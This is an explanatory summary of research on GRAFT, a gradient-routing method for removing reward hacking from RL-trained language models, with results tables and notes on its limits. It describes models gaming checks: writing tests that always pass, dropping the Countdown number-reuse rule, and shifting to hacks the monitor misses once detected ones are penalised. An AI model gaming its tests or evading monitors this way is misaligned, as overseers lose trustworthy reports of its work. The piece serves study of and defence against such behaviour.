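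Ward and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model playing Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 44, 19 and 35 to make 98. The model wrote both the solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only tests that always passed.

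| Model | Share of answers with a hack |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 4.7% |
| RL with a penalty for detected hacks | About 26% |
| Two sets of weights, both trained on everything, one then deleted | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deleting FORGET | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deleting FORGET | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model stopped writing tests that always passed and instead removed the rule about reusing numbers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. With GRAFT, the final model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model in a version of the game where cheating was impossible. The third row of the table shows that deleting half of the new weights removes the hacks only if that half contains them.

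GRAFT probably worked here because the model had already found a hack that earned reward. Removing the rule earned no more than writing a useless test, so the model had no incentive to discover it. This does not explain some smaller experiments, in which the model used undetected hacks throughout training and deleting FORGET still removed most of them. Ward and colleagues suggest that FORGET had learned something common to detected and undetected hacks, but they consider their evidence weak.

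Those smaller experiments used a model with 135 million weights in six toy environments. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor missed "indeed", and a model trained with penalties learned to use it consistently. GRAFT reduced hacking more than the other methods in these environments, though it relied partly on a penalty and often did worse than penalties on the intended task. To check that RETAIN worked by itself, the researchers trained it alone on some runs and penalized the hacks that the monitor flagged.

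The method fails if the model starts hacking in every run, because RETAIN then has no honest successes to learn from. For this reason, GRAFT did slightly worse than a penalty in one version of a sorting task. A simpler method, adding an instruction during training and removing it afterwards, worked as well as GRAFT when cheating was possible on only half of the Countdown problems.

The largest test used a 32-billion-weight model, which learned by imitating recorded programming sessions instead of by RL. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while the original model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, nearly every method kept hacking below about 5%, so GRAFT's benefit was unclear. Each result came from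 a single training run.

GRAFT's RL experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights and only single-turn tasks. The monitors followed simple rules, and the researchers chose environments where penalties were known to fail. Doing without a monitor looks even harder. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to recognise hacks from the model's internal activity, using a direction calculated from about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions. The method worked in simple settings but was not precise enough in realistic ones.
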